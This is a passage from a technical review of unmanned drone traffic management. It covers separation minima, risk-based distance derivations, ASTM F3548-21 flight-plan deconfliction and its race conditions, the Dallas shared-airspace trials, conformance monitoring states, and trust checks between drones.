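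These percentages are probably too low, for two reasons. The first is that Rahman and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the position error. They describe 30 metres as a bound that holds 95% of the time in one place and as a standard deviation in another. They also convert the bound into a standard deviation of 6.1 metres in each direction, which would keep 95% of positions within 15 metres. The missed-conflict figures match this smaller error. By a rough calculation, a true 95% bound of 30 metres would raise the 5-second figure above 1%.

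The other reason is that the calculation treats errors in successive reports as independent. Satellite-navigation errors often persist for many seconds, for instance when a signal reflects off a building. Ten reports with the same error give the software little more information than one. An operator should measure how long errors last before relying on a longer look-ahead to correct them.

Rahman and colleagues then simulated complete encounters in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, with 50,000 runs for each configuration. The drones sent updates once a second, and 20% of the updates were lost. The researchers compared two rules for avoiding a conflict: one pushes the drones apart at their predicted closest point, and the other makes the smallest change of velocity that should clear the circle.

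The two rules differed most when two drones flew at the same speed on courses only 2 degrees apart. With position errors, the first rule kept the drones more than 50 metres apart in over 98% of passes, while close to 96% of passes under the second rule came within that distance. With speed errors, close to 70% of passes under the second rule came within 50 metres. Drones that converge this slowly have little relative motion, so errors can easily outweigh a minimal correction. When the courses differed by 30 degrees, both rules usually kept the drones well over 50 metres apart, and the researchers suggest that designers could accept less separation in exchange for smaller detours.

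A minimum distance therefore has to be judged together with its avoidance rule. The evidence covers only pairs of drones flying at constant altitude and at 20 knots (about 10 metres a second) or less, which is less than half Wing's cruising speed. The researchers want the circle and the look-ahead to vary with speed, navigation accuracy and the reliability of communications. They leave wind, other drones' intentions and gradually failing sensors to future work.

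### Working back from an acceptable risk

The other way to set a distance begins with the number of accidents that society will tolerate. Engineers convert this into a maximum collision rate, then simulate traffic and increase the distance until the simulated rate is no higher than the maximum. The calculation uses the probabilities of errors and delays instead of adding up their worst cases.

Simulations rarely produce enough collisions to count, so researchers count near mid-air collisions and assume that a certain share of them would be real ones. For crewed aircraft, a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces this definition to a study group set up by the FAA, which used pilots' own estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses in 1968. According to *Aircraft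 Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be a real collision.

Weinert and colleagues looked for the smallest volume within which drones would still have a one-in-ten chance of colliding. They took the sizes of active models from an industry database and included only drones with a wingspan of 25 feet or less, which covered 1,725 of 2,438 models. Two drones with 25-foot wingspans take up 50 feet side by side, so they made that the minimum horizontal distance. They set the minimum vertical distance at 15 feet, based on the drones' heights. They calculated that the chance of a collision within this volume is about 10% if small drones are the most common. If large drones are the most common, the volume has to grow to 50 feet horizontally by 20 feet vertically, or 75 by 15.

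In about 300,000 simulated close encounters with no avoidance, 76.8% met the definition of a near mid-air collision for crewed aircraft and 9.1% met the new one. An operator who applied the crewed definition to drones would count more than eight times as many dangerous passes in the same traffic.

This measure applies to aircraft up to 12 feet high, including any load on a tether, so it does not cover a drone that has lowered a package to a garden. It also excludes drones carrying safety-critical loads such as lifesaving medical supplies, which would rule out Zipline's blood deliveries. Weinert and colleagues left out position error because they wanted to measure what happened in a simulation, so a fleet that kept its drones 50 feet apart would have no margin for position error.

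BUBBLES, a European research project that ran from 2020 to 2022, derived minimum distances between drones. BUBBLES (2022) limits deaths from all causes to one per million flight hours and allots a quarter of that, or one death per 4 million hours, to mid-air collisions. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the project converted this limit into a maximum collision rate and then into minimum distances for pairs of aircraft.

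To illustrate the conversion, suppose that one mid-air collision in a hundred kills somebody on the ground. The limit then allows one collision per 40,000 flight hours or, at one collision for every ten near mid-air collisions, one near mid-air collision per 4,000 hours. If only one collision in a thousand killed somebody, the limit would allow ten times as many collisions. An operator over a dense suburb and one over farmland could therefore arrive at quite different minimum distances from the same limit.

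*U-space separation management service*, by Claramunt Puchol, Chuquitarco Jiménez and colleagues, gives the distances that BUBBLES used in its test flights. The distances depend on the flight's European risk category. The open category is for low-risk flights, the specific category is for flights that need a risk assessment (graded I to VI), and the certified category is for the riskiest flights.

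| Type of flight | Minimum separation, horizontal (m) | Alert distance, horizontal (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Open, subcategories A1 and A2 | 55 | 145 |
| Open, subcategory A3 | 96 | 277 |
| Specific, grades I–II | 112 | 330 |
| Specific, grades III–IV | 123 | 367 |
| Specific, grades V–VI | 131 | 392 |
| No passengers | 209 | 644 |
| Passengers | 235 | 722 |

The vertical minimum is 11.8 metres for every type. The delivery missions in the trial flew in the specific category, so the project's horizontal minimum for them was roughly three times the 40 metres of Iqbal and colleagues. BUBBLES also sets its own threshold for a near mid-air collision, at 7.62 metres horizontally and 2.29 metres vertically. It cites a later article by Weinert and colleagues for these distances, but they are half of 50 and 15 feet, possibly because the project read those figures as diameters.

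BUBBLES changed the minimum distance during flight. In April 2022, 14 drones from seven operators flew over 15 square kilometres near Valencia while the team added position errors, delays and lost messages. When the position error exceeded 3 metres horizontally or 3.5 metres vertically, the system increased both the minimum distance and the alert distance. When fewer than 95% of messages arrived, it increased the alert distance to allow for the extra time.

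Of 370 conflicts in the trial, 18 breached the minimum separation, and two of those became near mid-air collisions, one of them between drones that had taken off from the same spot. The result is encouraging, but people resolved the conflicts by making their drones climb or descend after an alert on their controllers. The trial shows that a system can adjust distances during flight, but it provides little evidence on whether 112 metres is right for an automated fleet.

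The numbers are also provisional, and no regulator has made them a rule. BUBBLES gives minima of 60 to 260 metres, slightly above the range in the test flights. Balbastre (2023), in *Defining the BUilding Basic BLocks for a U-Space SEparation Management Service*, places the work between levels 2 and 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale.

### What a larger minimum costs

A larger minimum leaves room for fewer drones. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* warns that applying the near-collision volume for crewed aircraft to small drones makes estimates of airspace capacity too conservative and could hurt the economics of drone services. Claramunt Puchol and colleagues argue that a single fixed minimum would have to suit the most demanding aircraft and would waste space for all the others. Neither paper measures how much capacity would be lost.

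A larger minimum distance reduces the number of drones that can fly. On a one-way route at 20 metres a second, a gap of 40 metres would allow 1,800 drones an hour, 100 metres would allow 720, and 300 metres would allow 240. If drones cross the same area in every direction at one height, the number that fit falls with the square of the distance, so going from 40 to 100 metres cuts it to less than a sixth. Using several heights adds limited capacity, because Wing's drones cruise between 150 and 200 feet and that band holds only two levels spaced 11.8 metres apart.

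Drones can fly closer together on one-way routes. If the drone in front brakes hard, the one behind travels 40 metres during the 2-second delay and then brakes over the same distance as the leader. Adding 20 metres for position error and a 40-metre minimum gives a gap of 100 metres, compared with 240 metres for drones flying head-on.

Even a minimum distance of 100 metres would leave far more capacity than fleets use today. Amazon's sites average about 200 flights a day, while one route with that spacing could carry 720 an hour. The more immediate drawback of a larger distance is extra alerts. When the BUBBLES team stopped the tracking software to simulate a fault, the alert distance jumped and the number of conflicts peaked, although the drones were not necessarily closer together. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that unnecessary alerts tire pilots and make them distrust the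 system. A remote pilot with 100 drones would have little time to sort real conflicts from false ones.

Space will run short first around the docks and shops where flights converge, but drones fly more slowly there. If each drone flies at 5 metres a second and the other assumptions are unchanged, the head-on alert distance falls from 240 metres to about 86 metres. Braking accounts for only 6 of those metres and position error for 20, so near a dock an operator would gain more room from more accurate position measurements than from harder braking.

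## Planning flights that do not conflict

Once an operator has chosen a minimum distance, its orchestrator has to include that distance in the airspace reserved for each flight. Suppliers in the shared American network do this under ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21, 2021). The standard covers only planning. It excludes drones outside the network, and it covers crewed aircraft only when an authorised body has marked off a block of airspace around their flight.

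### Reserving space and time

In F3548-21, an operational intent contains timed blocks of airspace called four-dimensional volumes, each touching or overlapping the next. A volume's time window starts at the earliest moment the drone could enter it and ends at the latest moment the drone could leave. Two flights conflict if a volume from one shares at least one point in space with a volume from the other and their time windows overlap.

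The supplier sizes each volume from the drone's total system error, so an accurate drone needs less room than an inaccurate one. It also adds time for a late departure or an unexpected wind. Suppose a drone takes off at noon, cruises at 27 metres a second (60 miles an hour), and may run up to 15 seconds early or late at any point. Its outbound flight might look like this:

| Part of the flight | When the drone should be there | Time reserved |
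|---|---|---|
| Climb above the dock | 12:00:00–12:00:20 | 11:59:45–12:00:35 |
| First 1,350 m of the route | 12:00:20–12:01:10 | 12:00:05–12:01:25 |
| Second 1,350 m of the route | 12:01:10–12:02:00 | 12:00:55–12:02:15 |
| Hover while lowering the package | 12:02:00–12:02:40 | 12:01:45–12:02:55 |

These reservations can limit traffic far more than the minimum distance does. Another drone on the same route cannot enter the first cruise volume until the reservation ends, so the two have to fly 80 seconds apart, which allows 50 seconds to cross the volume and 30 seconds of margin. At that interval, the route can carry 45 flights an hour. With volumes only 135 metres long, the interval would fall to 35 seconds and the route could carry about 100 flights an hour. Shortening the volumes further would gain little because the 30 seconds of margin would remain. To go much beyond 100, the operator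 would have to make its drones more punctual.

ASTM leaves the number of volumes to the supplier but limits the total number of corners, because each corner adds computation. Volumes that are too coarse produce false conflicts. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA that combined live test flights with simulations, found that dividing flights into segments reduced delays and conflicts overall.

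The definition of a conflict includes no minimum distance, so two volumes that almost touch do not conflict, even if drones at their edges would pass within a few metres of each other. To keep drones 40 metres apart, each company would have to add about 20 metres to the sides of its volumes, on top of the allowance for errors, and trust its neighbour to do the same.

Suppliers share volumes instead of routes so that only the supplier planning a flight needs to know how its drone flies. If they exchanged routes, every supplier would need an accurate model of every other company's aircraft. ASTM expects they would fall back on assumptions that suit the least capable drone.

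### One plan accepted, one rejected

The Discovery and Synchronization Service is a directory that stores each flight's approximate location and the contact details of the supplier that manages it, but not the flight plan. A search returns every flight that overlaps and, because the locations are coarse, some that are only close. Several synchronised copies run at once, so suppliers can switch to another if one fails.

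Every plan has an opaque version number, a unique code that changes whenever the plan changes. Suppliers use these numbers to prove that they have seen the latest version of their neighbours' plans.

Suppose company A wants to fly the noon delivery in the table. Company B already has a drone that will cross the second half of A's route, with a reservation from 12:00:30 to 12:01:10. The exchange then runs as follows:

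1. A's supplier searches the directory for flights near its route and gets back B's flight, with the address of B's supplier.
2. A's supplier fetches the full plan from B's supplier, including its current version number.
3. A's supplier compares the two plans. A's reservation for the second half of the route starts at 12:00:55, 15 seconds before B's ends, so the flights conflict.
4. A's supplier delays take-off by 20 seconds. The reservation now starts at 12:01:15, and the conflict disappears.
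5. A's supplier submits the new plan to the directory together with B's version number. The directory confirms that A's supplier has the current number for every flight nearby, and registers the plan.
6. A's supplier notifies the other suppliers that have subscribed to news about that area.

A drone that kept exactly to schedule would have entered the second half of the route just as B's reservation ended, so the margins caused most of this conflict. ASTM deliberately lets each supplier choose the fix in step 4, so A's supplier could have chosen a different route or altitude instead.

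If company C registers a flight nearby after A's search but before A's submission, A's supplier has no version number for C's flight. The submission then fails, and the reply lists the flights that A's supplier missed. InterUSS, an open-source project that provides test software for suppliers, tests this case. The software registers one flight, tries to register an overlapping flight without the first one's version number, and checks that the attempt fails and that the reply lists the conflict. In the example, A's supplier fetches C's plan and compares it with A's. If the two do not overlap, it resubmits A's plan with both version numbers.

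The version numbers show that A's supplier had B's current plan, but not that it compared the plans correctly. The directory cannot repeat the comparison because it has only approximate locations. A bug in one company's geometry software could therefore put two overlapping flights on the register even if every version number is correct. Jessen calls accepted flights "provably deconflicted", which is true only if each supplier's software works. This is one reason testing matters a great deal. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, a supplier must pass the InterUSS tests to join the American network.

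### A central planner or a federation

A company that is the only operator in an airspace can plan all its flights in one place. *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (2026) describes STRADA, a planner of this kind for air taxis. Its designers write the safety and operating rules as logical constraints, and a solver searches before departure for routes that satisfy all of them. In the example above, under a federation of suppliers, A had to adapt because B had registered first. A central planner could have delayed either A's drone or B's, whichever delay affected customers less.

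| | Central planner | Federation of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Every drone's route, battery charge and next order | Each supplier knows this about its own drones, and sees only the reserved volumes of the others |
| How it removes a conflict | Moves either flight | Changes the newer plan |
| What a software failure does | Can halt planning for the whole fleet | Grounds the failed supplier's new flights, and may block other companies' flights nearby |
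| What a planning error does | Can affect every route | Can put one company's drone in the path of another's |
| How it settles priority | The company decides | The regulator sets priority levels, and within a level the earlier plan usually keeps its space |

The problem in the third row has already occurred. Butterworth-Hayes reports in *One year on* that failures in one company's system sometimes stopped the rest of the American network from authorising new flights. These failures happened while suppliers were still qualifying, and people in the industry described them as very rare and quickly fixed. The exchange described above suggests how they could spread. If B's server is down, A's supplier cannot get the version number of B's plan, so it cannot register a flight nearby.

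ASTM regards this as fail-safe, because a supplier that cannot plan a flight does not launch it. That is true of a drone on its dock, but a drone already in the air may need a new plan when the network cannot accept one. The network therefore needs an agreed way to declare a supplier down so that the others can continue. This procedure is known as availability arbitration, and the FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on a field test of the standard, listed it among the remaining gaps.

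### Who gets the space first

A lower-priority flight has to plan around a higher-priority one, but ASTM lets regulators define the priority levels. The FAA's *Operator Consortium Discussion* lists the kinds of flight that need priority, including emergency, military, national security, air ambulance and police flights.

CNA drew on experience in the Dallas area to develop a scheme with four priority levels. Package delivery has the lowest priority, below inspections of bridges and pipelines, time-sensitive public safety missions, and emergencies such as search and rescue. Operators declare their own level, so the scheme depends on their honesty or on someone checking their declarations. Even an emergency flight may not displace a drone that is already airborne.

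In CNA's high-density simulations, a first-filed rule with priority levels raised cancellations by 15% on average and cut the number of replanned flights by 22%. Higher-priority flights got their slots more often, so delivery companies probably had most of the cancellations. When CNA replaced the first-filed rule with a lottery, delays and conflicts fell overall, although CNA warns that other scenarios need testing. The simulations probably overstate how often flights compete for space, because CNA did not let drones avoid each other by flying at different altitudes.

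First-filed rules also favor companies that can plan early. A shop that takes an order at 12:00 for delivery at 12:15 cannot reserve its airspace the day before, while an inspection company with a fixed schedule can. F3548-21 contains no fairness requirements, though it requires suppliers to keep logs that could help in writing later rules. ASTM began revising the standard in February 2023 to add priority, preemption, negotiation and fairness (ASTM, 2023). NASA has worked with police forces in Fort Worth, Arlington and Irving on tools that give public safety drones priority over commercial ones.

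### Forty flights replanning at once

Repeating a check adds little work when traffic is light. Jessen simulated a busier case, in which 40 waiting flights and one airborne drone all needed new plans. The simulated network had one directory and two suppliers that shared the 40 flights, and it ran in real time on a single computer.

Jessen ran the scenario many times and varied the period over which the 40 new plans arrived. When the plans arrived over 30 seconds, 95% of the checks finished within about 30 seconds.

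The delay came from a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Suppose operator 1 submits a flight to supplier 1, and a moment later operator 2 submits one to supplier 2. Both suppliers fetch the current plans and start comparing them with the new flights. Supplier 2 finishes first and registers its flight. Supplier 1's version numbers are now incomplete, so it has to fetch and compare the plans again, even though operator 1 submitted first. Meanwhile, supplier 2 may register another flight. Jessen allowed each flight five attempts.

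If 40 plans in 30 seconds are split evenly between two suppliers, the other supplier tries to register a flight every 1.5 seconds on average. If those flights arrive at random and all succeed, a check that takes one second has about a 51% chance of finishing before the next one is registered, and only about 3% of flights would fail five times in a row. If the check takes three seconds, the chance of finishing in time falls to about 14%, and nearly half of the flights would fail all five attempts. The real failure rates would be lower, since failed plans do not disturb anybody else, but this rough calculation shows how a modest slowdown can become severe.

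Jessen's suppliers could only accept or reject a plan, not reroute the drone or negotiate. If one slow check uses 30 of an airborne drone's 60 seconds and the supplier rejects the plan, the operator has little chance of finding another route and checking it in time.

A drone's supplier does not need version numbers to declare that a flight is off its plan, so it can warn its neighbours immediately. It needs version numbers only to get the drone back into an accepted plan.

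The 40 flights that caused the congestion were all on the ground, where a minute's delay would have done little harm. Giving airborne flights priority would remove much of the danger. Jessen concludes that the network needs some form of synchronisation or priority, and plans to test basic versions.

Jessen also tested how connection speed affects access to airspace. With normal connections, one of supplier 1's flights failed every time. As Jessen slowed supplier 2's link to the directory, that flight succeeded more often. The competing flights did not overlap directly, but were linked through one or two others. For example, if flight P overlaps flight Q, P gets its space only if Q has not registered first, and Q's chances may depend on a third flight.

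First come, first served ranks flights by when their requests reach the directory, not by when customers placed their orders. A company could therefore win airspace by moving its servers closer to the directory, and an attacker could take airspace away from a company by flooding its connection with traffic. Neither would break a rule about which flights have priority.

The 30-second figure comes from one hypothetical scenario and one set of programs. Faster software or a less crowded area would move the point at which the network slows down, but the race would remain as long as suppliers compete to register first.

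### Aircraft that coordinate without a planner

If shared planning is slow, aircraft might instead avoid conflicts by coordinating as they fly. Aloor and Balakrishnan tested this in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, using simulated fixed-wing aircraft passing through narrow corridors. No controller assigned them slots. Each aircraft knew its own position and speed, its place in the corridor and the positions of its two nearest neighbours, and a neural network passed on some information about aircraft further away. The aircraft learned by trial and error and were penalised for coming within 300 metres of one another.

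The researchers tested three layouts with three, five and ten aircraft, and ran 100 random trials of each combination. They measured the share of time in the corridors during which aircraft were less than 300 metres apart, close enough that a real system would need to intervene.

| Layout | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corridor | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Two corridors in a row | 1% | 6% | 17% |
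| One corridor that splits in two | 2% | 7% | 12% |

With ten aircraft, breaches in the first two layouts brought aircraft 97 metres too close on average, leaving a gap of about 200 metres, while those in the split layout brought them 41 metres too close. No aircraft collided, and they stayed inside the corridors at least 94% of the time. Fewer reached their destination within the 150-second limit, though. In the two-corridor layout, the share fell from 98% with three aircraft to 83% with ten.

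The distances for smaller groups are less reliable. For three aircraft, the paper gives an average breach of 0 metres with a standard deviation of 36 to 48 metres, which is impossible for a quantity that can only range from 0 to 300 metres. The percentages in the table are more reliable.

The sharp rise with ten aircraft probably had two causes. The aircraft had trained only in groups of three, and they had too little room, since a corridor 1.6 kilometres long holds only six aircraft in single file at 300-metre spacing. A planner could send ten aircraft through at 50 metres a second in about a minute by having one enter every six seconds. Without a planner, they arrived together and had to form a queue in the air.

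These aircraft flew at 111 to 324 kilometres an hour, a range mostly above delivery-drone speeds, and stayed much farther apart, so the percentages do not apply directly to a delivery fleet. But they do suggest that drones might handle most spacing themselves in light traffic, while somebody has to stagger flights around a busy dock before they take off.

### Shared airspace around Dallas

The best evidence from real operations comes from the Dallas–Fort Worth area. According to CANSO's *Wing Simulating Sharing the Dallas Skies*, seven operators and one service supplier joined a project there to make the planning exchange work. They began by simulating a realistic day of commercial flights. The first live flights under the system followed on 25 June 2024, with Manna and Wing as operators and ANRA Technologies as the supplier.

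Membership in the project has grown quickly. Five companies joined at first, according to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of Virginia Tech's report on the project. Butterworth-Hayes counted 13 participants in five states a year after the first flights, and McNabb gives 17 for January 2026. Not all of them fly in the same place, and the figures Flytrex and Wing published for January and February 2026 cover only those two companies in two suburbs.

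The companies' figure of zero conflicts counts plans and does not measure distances in the air. It is also the result to expect unless the software fails, because the network cannot register a plan until its supplier has removed any conflict. It would be more useful to know how many plans failed on the first attempt, how long flights waited as a result, and how often drones left their reserved volumes, but the published results do not include these figures.

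The traffic was also light, at roughly 260 deliveries a day (about 8,000 over 31 active days). Both companies flew for more than ten hours a day, so the average was at most about 26 deliveries an hour, or one every two or three minutes across both suburbs. Jessen's network slowed down when it received 40 plans in 30 seconds, well over 100 times that rate. Daily flights more than tripled between January and February, but even at several times the present volume, plans would arrive fast enough to test Jessen's result only if a sudden closure forced many flights to replan at once.

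Sources disagree about how automatic the coordination is. Wing says the two companies exchange flight plans and adjust paths without manual coordination. CNA, whose project ended in September 2025, wrote that operators in the Dallas area resolved conflicts by hand, case by case. Software may have since taken over routine overlaps, or people may still step in for unusual cases such as priority flights. An operator that wants to copy the Texas arrangement should find out how much of the coordination is still manual, because manual coordination will not keep up as traffic grows.

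Apart from the outages, most of the reported difficulties were organisational. The founding companies had to agree on how to treat priority flights. Newcomers without a background in aviation sometimes understood the concept differently, so the companies had to keep revising their joint rules. Each revision takes 90 days. New suppliers have 60 days to qualify, with an automatic 30-day extension, and some still missed the deadline. Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) describes an agreement with a dispute procedure and two committees, one for administration and one for technical changes. Butterworth-Hayes reports no major safety incidents in the first year.

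That record is too short to confirm how much planning reduces the risk of collision. ASTM estimates that planning cuts mid-air collisions between drones by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their plans.

Planning can prevent a collision only if both drones take part. If 90% of the drones in an area take part and drones meet at random, both take part in only 81% of meetings. The other 19% are unaffected, so planning could reduce collisions about fivefold at best. A hundredfold reduction would require about 99.5% of drones to take part, even if those drones all followed their plans perfectly. Delivery companies can reach that level among themselves, but a suburb also has hobbyists, photographers and roof inspectors who may never file a plan.

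Planning is also limited because drones can depart from their plans. The NASA study *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* relates the effectiveness of planning to the likelihood that flights go wrong, and works out when planning alone cannot meet a safety target. In those cases, operators also need to know during the flight which drones have strayed.

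## Checking in flight that drones keep to their plans

A headwind, a late departure or a faulty sensor can push a drone off its plan soon after take-off. Other operators have planned around the space it reserved, so someone has to notice when it strays and warn them. In F3548-21, ASTM calls this service conformance monitoring for situational awareness. Each supplier watches its own flights and, when one leaves its plan, notifies the suppliers of nearby flights.

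### What the supplier compares

A position report gives the drone's latitude, longitude, altitude and the time. The supplier compares it with the flight's operational intent. The drone conforms if it is inside one of its reserved volumes during that volume's time window, so it can fail the check just by being late. In the noon delivery from the planning example, the reservation for the first half of the route ends at 12:01:25. A drone running 20 seconds late leaves that stretch at 12:01:30, so it is out of conformance for five seconds even if it is exactly on its planned path. Lateness often builds up gradually, so a monitor that tracked it could give earlier warning. NASA flew drones at Moffett Field in California in 2020 to test whether this kind of monitoring was feasible, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NASA conformance monitoring exercise at Moffat Field*.

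Silence counts as well. If no report arrives for longer than a set threshold, the supplier treats the flight as nonconforming.

Where radio doesn't reach, such as inside a tunnel or a transmission tower, operators can check their drones another way if the aviation authority approves. A person might watch the drone, or onboard software might check its position and correct its course, with the operator reporting only failures of that software. Onboard checking would save a delivery fleet a lot of radio traffic, but operators of nearby drones would learn of a problem only if the failing drone's operator noticed it.

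ASTM requires operators to draw their volumes so that the drone is inside them for at least 95% of the flight, which allows one minute outside in a 20-minute flight. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, point out that the 95% figure is not enough to calculate a collision risk, and propose that the standard also specify how the drone's positions are distributed. Drones that meet the requirement can stray by very different distances. If sideways errors follow a normal distribution and a volume extends 20 metres either side of the route, a drone that just meets the requirement will be more than 30 metres off its line for about 0.3% of the time, or four seconds in 20 minutes. A drone that a gust carries 200 metres away for a minute also meets it.

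A supplier can also check an operator's record over many flights. Frequent nonconformance suggests that the operator draws its volumes too small, overestimates its drones' performance or has poor procedures. After field-testing the standard, the FAA listed this long-run monitoring among the gaps that needed work.

### From normal to contingent

A supplier keeps every flight in one of five states.

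| State | What it means | What other suppliers plan around |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan is on the register and has no forbidden conflicts | The reserved volumes |
| Activated | The flight is using its plan | The reserved volumes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its plan but may return | The reserved volumes, plus extra ones where the drone may go |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow its plan | Only the volumes where the drone may go |
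| Ended | The flight has finished with the airspace | Nothing |

If wind pushes drone A out of its volumes, its supplier's software automatically changes the flight to Nonconforming and adds a volume that covers where A is likely to travel. The new volume may overlap other flights because it is meant to show what is happening. If it overlaps drone B's plan, B's supplier receives a notice and can ask for A's current position. B's operator then decides whether to reroute, avoid A another way, or carry on.

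If A gets back inside its plan, or inside a new conflict-free plan, its supplier removes the extra volume and returns the flight to Activated. If A cannot get back, the flight becomes Contingent. A remote pilot or the operator's software can declare this, and a supplier can do so when equipment data show that the operator has lost control. A flight may also have to become Contingent when its drone dodges another aircraft and nobody can find a conflict-free plan from its new position. A Contingent flight can never return to Activated.

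A flight may also stay Nonconforming only for a limited time, but this limit is a last resort, because neighbours are warned when the flight becomes Nonconforming. ASTM's overview of the standard gives only "a defined time-out period" and leaves numerical values to an annex, so an operator that plans around a 60-second limit should confirm it in the annex and in its regulator's rules. The overview doesn't set a reporting interval either. *Analysis of UTM tracking performance for conformance monitoring* (Dai, Quek and colleagues, 2023) describes drone tracking for traffic management as at an early stage and under-standardised.

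A supplier could exploit the freedom to overlap other flights by registering a new flight directly as Nonconforming, which would get it space without a conflict check. InterUSS tests for this by trying to create flights in the Nonconforming and Contingent states and confirming that the directory rejects them. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers of conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted test system.

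### When planning needs monitoring

The NASA study *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* estimates how rarely drones must stray for planning to be enough without monitoring. In its model, each flight has a 1/x chance of straying, and there are m flights an hour. A drone that strays has completed half its reserved volumes on average, so the study uses 1/(2x) as the chance that a flight's reservations have become invalid. It estimates the chance that planning works for all m flights as (1 − 1/(2x)) raised to the power m(m − 1).

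In their example, the collision risk is 1 in 10,000 without planning and the target is 1 in 10 million. At 10 flights an hour, the formula allows one flight in about 45,000 to stray from its plan. At 26 flights an hour, the highest average rate implied by the Flytrex and Wing figures for Texas, it allows one in about 325,000.

The formula is probably too strict. It multiplies the chances for every pair of flights as if the pairs were independent, so with 26 flights it counts each flight 25 times. Counting each flight once would allow about one flight in 13,000 to stray. The model also assumes that one stray drone removes the benefit of planning from every flight in that hour. Even one in 13,000 is demanding, and operators have not published figures showing whether they meet it.

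However, the researchers assume that monitoring works instantly and that operators then resolve every conflict. With a 10-second delay, a drone would travel about 270 metres before its neighbours were alerted. The study therefore shows when planning alone falls short, but not how much monitoring would help. In *Safety Assessment of Conformance Monitoring for Situational Awareness in UTM Operations*, Kuo, Xue and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic that included contingent drones and found that planning and monitoring together were safer than planning alone.

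The need for monitoring also depends on whom the target protects. With a target of 15 injuries on the ground per million flight hours, the study finds that planning is enough over rural, suburban and urban areas, and that monitoring is needed only over dense crowds. But that target would permit 766 injuries a year at 10,000 flights an hour for 14 hours a day. If the target is ten injuries a year, drones may stray much less often over crowded places than over farmland.

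The urban result has little margin. The researchers estimate 0.06 injuries per collision over a city with 5,000 people per square mile, assuming that falling debris covers 72 square metres. Those assumptions give about 0.14 injuries per collision, which raises the injury rate without planning to 14 per million flight hours, just under the looser target.

### Checking a neighbour against its digital twin

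Conformance monitoring shows whether a drone is inside a block of air that may be more than a kilometre long. Iqbal and colleagues also want to check how the drone behaves inside that block, using the digital twin that each drone shares with its neighbours. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) describes the exchange. Drone A asks drone B for its twin, checks that the twin is harmless, and then compares B's actual behaviour with the twin as they fly.

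The example twin is a finite-state machine, a list of modes with rules for moving from one to another. It has 23 states, numbered S1 to S23. A drone that detects an object could reach the state for keeping its distance as follows:

1. In S3 (flight navigation updates), the drone finds an object and moves to S5.
2. In S5 (object detection), the object is still there, so the drone moves to S7.
3. In S7 (lane changing), the drone changes lanes and returns to S3.
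4. In S3, it no longer finds an object and moves to S8.
5. In S8 (drone signal interface), the next decision concerns speed, so it moves to S9.
6. In S9 (speed information), it needs to adjust its spacing and moves to S20.
7. In S20 (maintain the distance), it keeps an appropriate distance from the other drone, then returns to S9.

The route is indirect because S5 has no link to S20. The drone reaches S8, and from there S20, only when S3 detects no object. If "object" includes other drones, a drone cannot enter the state for keeping its distance while it still detects the drone it should avoid. The design makes more sense if objects are things like buildings, and other drones' positions arrive by radio through S8.

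From S5, the drone can also stop in S4 if the object takes a long time to clear, or carry out a contingency plan in S6 to get around it. The conditions for these choices overlap, so two programmers could build different state machines from the same description. A checking drone would have to accept several reactions as correct, and might miss a wrong one.

### What a mismatch triggers

When drone B departs from its twin, drone A should respond, for example by avoiding B, slowing down or stopping, but Iqbal and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing among these. Suppose B should be following 40 metres behind A, but its software fails and it starts closing at 5 metres a second. If A slowed down or stopped, B would reach it sooner, so A has to move aside or speed up.

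A also needs a tolerance, because position reports contain errors. With a tolerance of 20 metres, the combined position error used in the earlier distance calculation, A detects the problem after four seconds, when half of the 40-metre gap is gone. With a tolerance of 5 metres, A detects it after one second, but ordinary position errors will set off false alarms.

A also cannot see which state B is in. It sees only B's position, speed and heading, and a drone in light braking (S17) may look much like one that is decelerating (S23). If B reports its own state, A has to rely on that report being correct.

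### When a drone's own checks and its neighbour's reputation disagree

Iqbal and colleagues use these checks to build trust between drones. Drone A's direct trust in drone B comes from its own experience of B. It depends on whether B declares what it intends (openness) and does what it declared (honesty). Indirect trust comes from B's reputation, which neighbouring drones can pass on or the orchestrator can store. Buhnova notes that a central record creates a single point of failure, while drones that share opinions with each other have to compute trust honestly and without bias.

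The drone then combines direct and indirect trust into one decision. Buhnova lists several ways to do this, including weighted sums, probability models and explicit policies. The choice of method matters most when direct and indirect trust differ. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1 and A trusts any drone that scores at least 0.5.

| Case | A's own check of B | B's reputation | Average | Lower score |
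|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has 3,000 clean flights, but a control fault began a minute ago | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.58: trust | 0.2: keep away |
| B had a fault last month, and engineers have repaired it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55: trust | 0.2: keep away |

With the new fault, averaging the scores can mask the problem A sees, because the drone's good record raises the result. Taking the lower score avoids this, but A would then keep dodging the repaired drone. A better policy is to react at once to any serious mismatch, whatever the drone's reputation, and to use a poor reputation only to add distance or prompt an inspection. An unnecessary dodge usually delays A by a few seconds, while misplaced trust can lead to a collision.

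If drone A's estimate of its own position is wrong, drone B will seem to have strayed, and A may report B by mistake. An orchestrator can catch this by comparing reports. If A reports B, C and D within a minute and no other drone does, the fault is probably in A.

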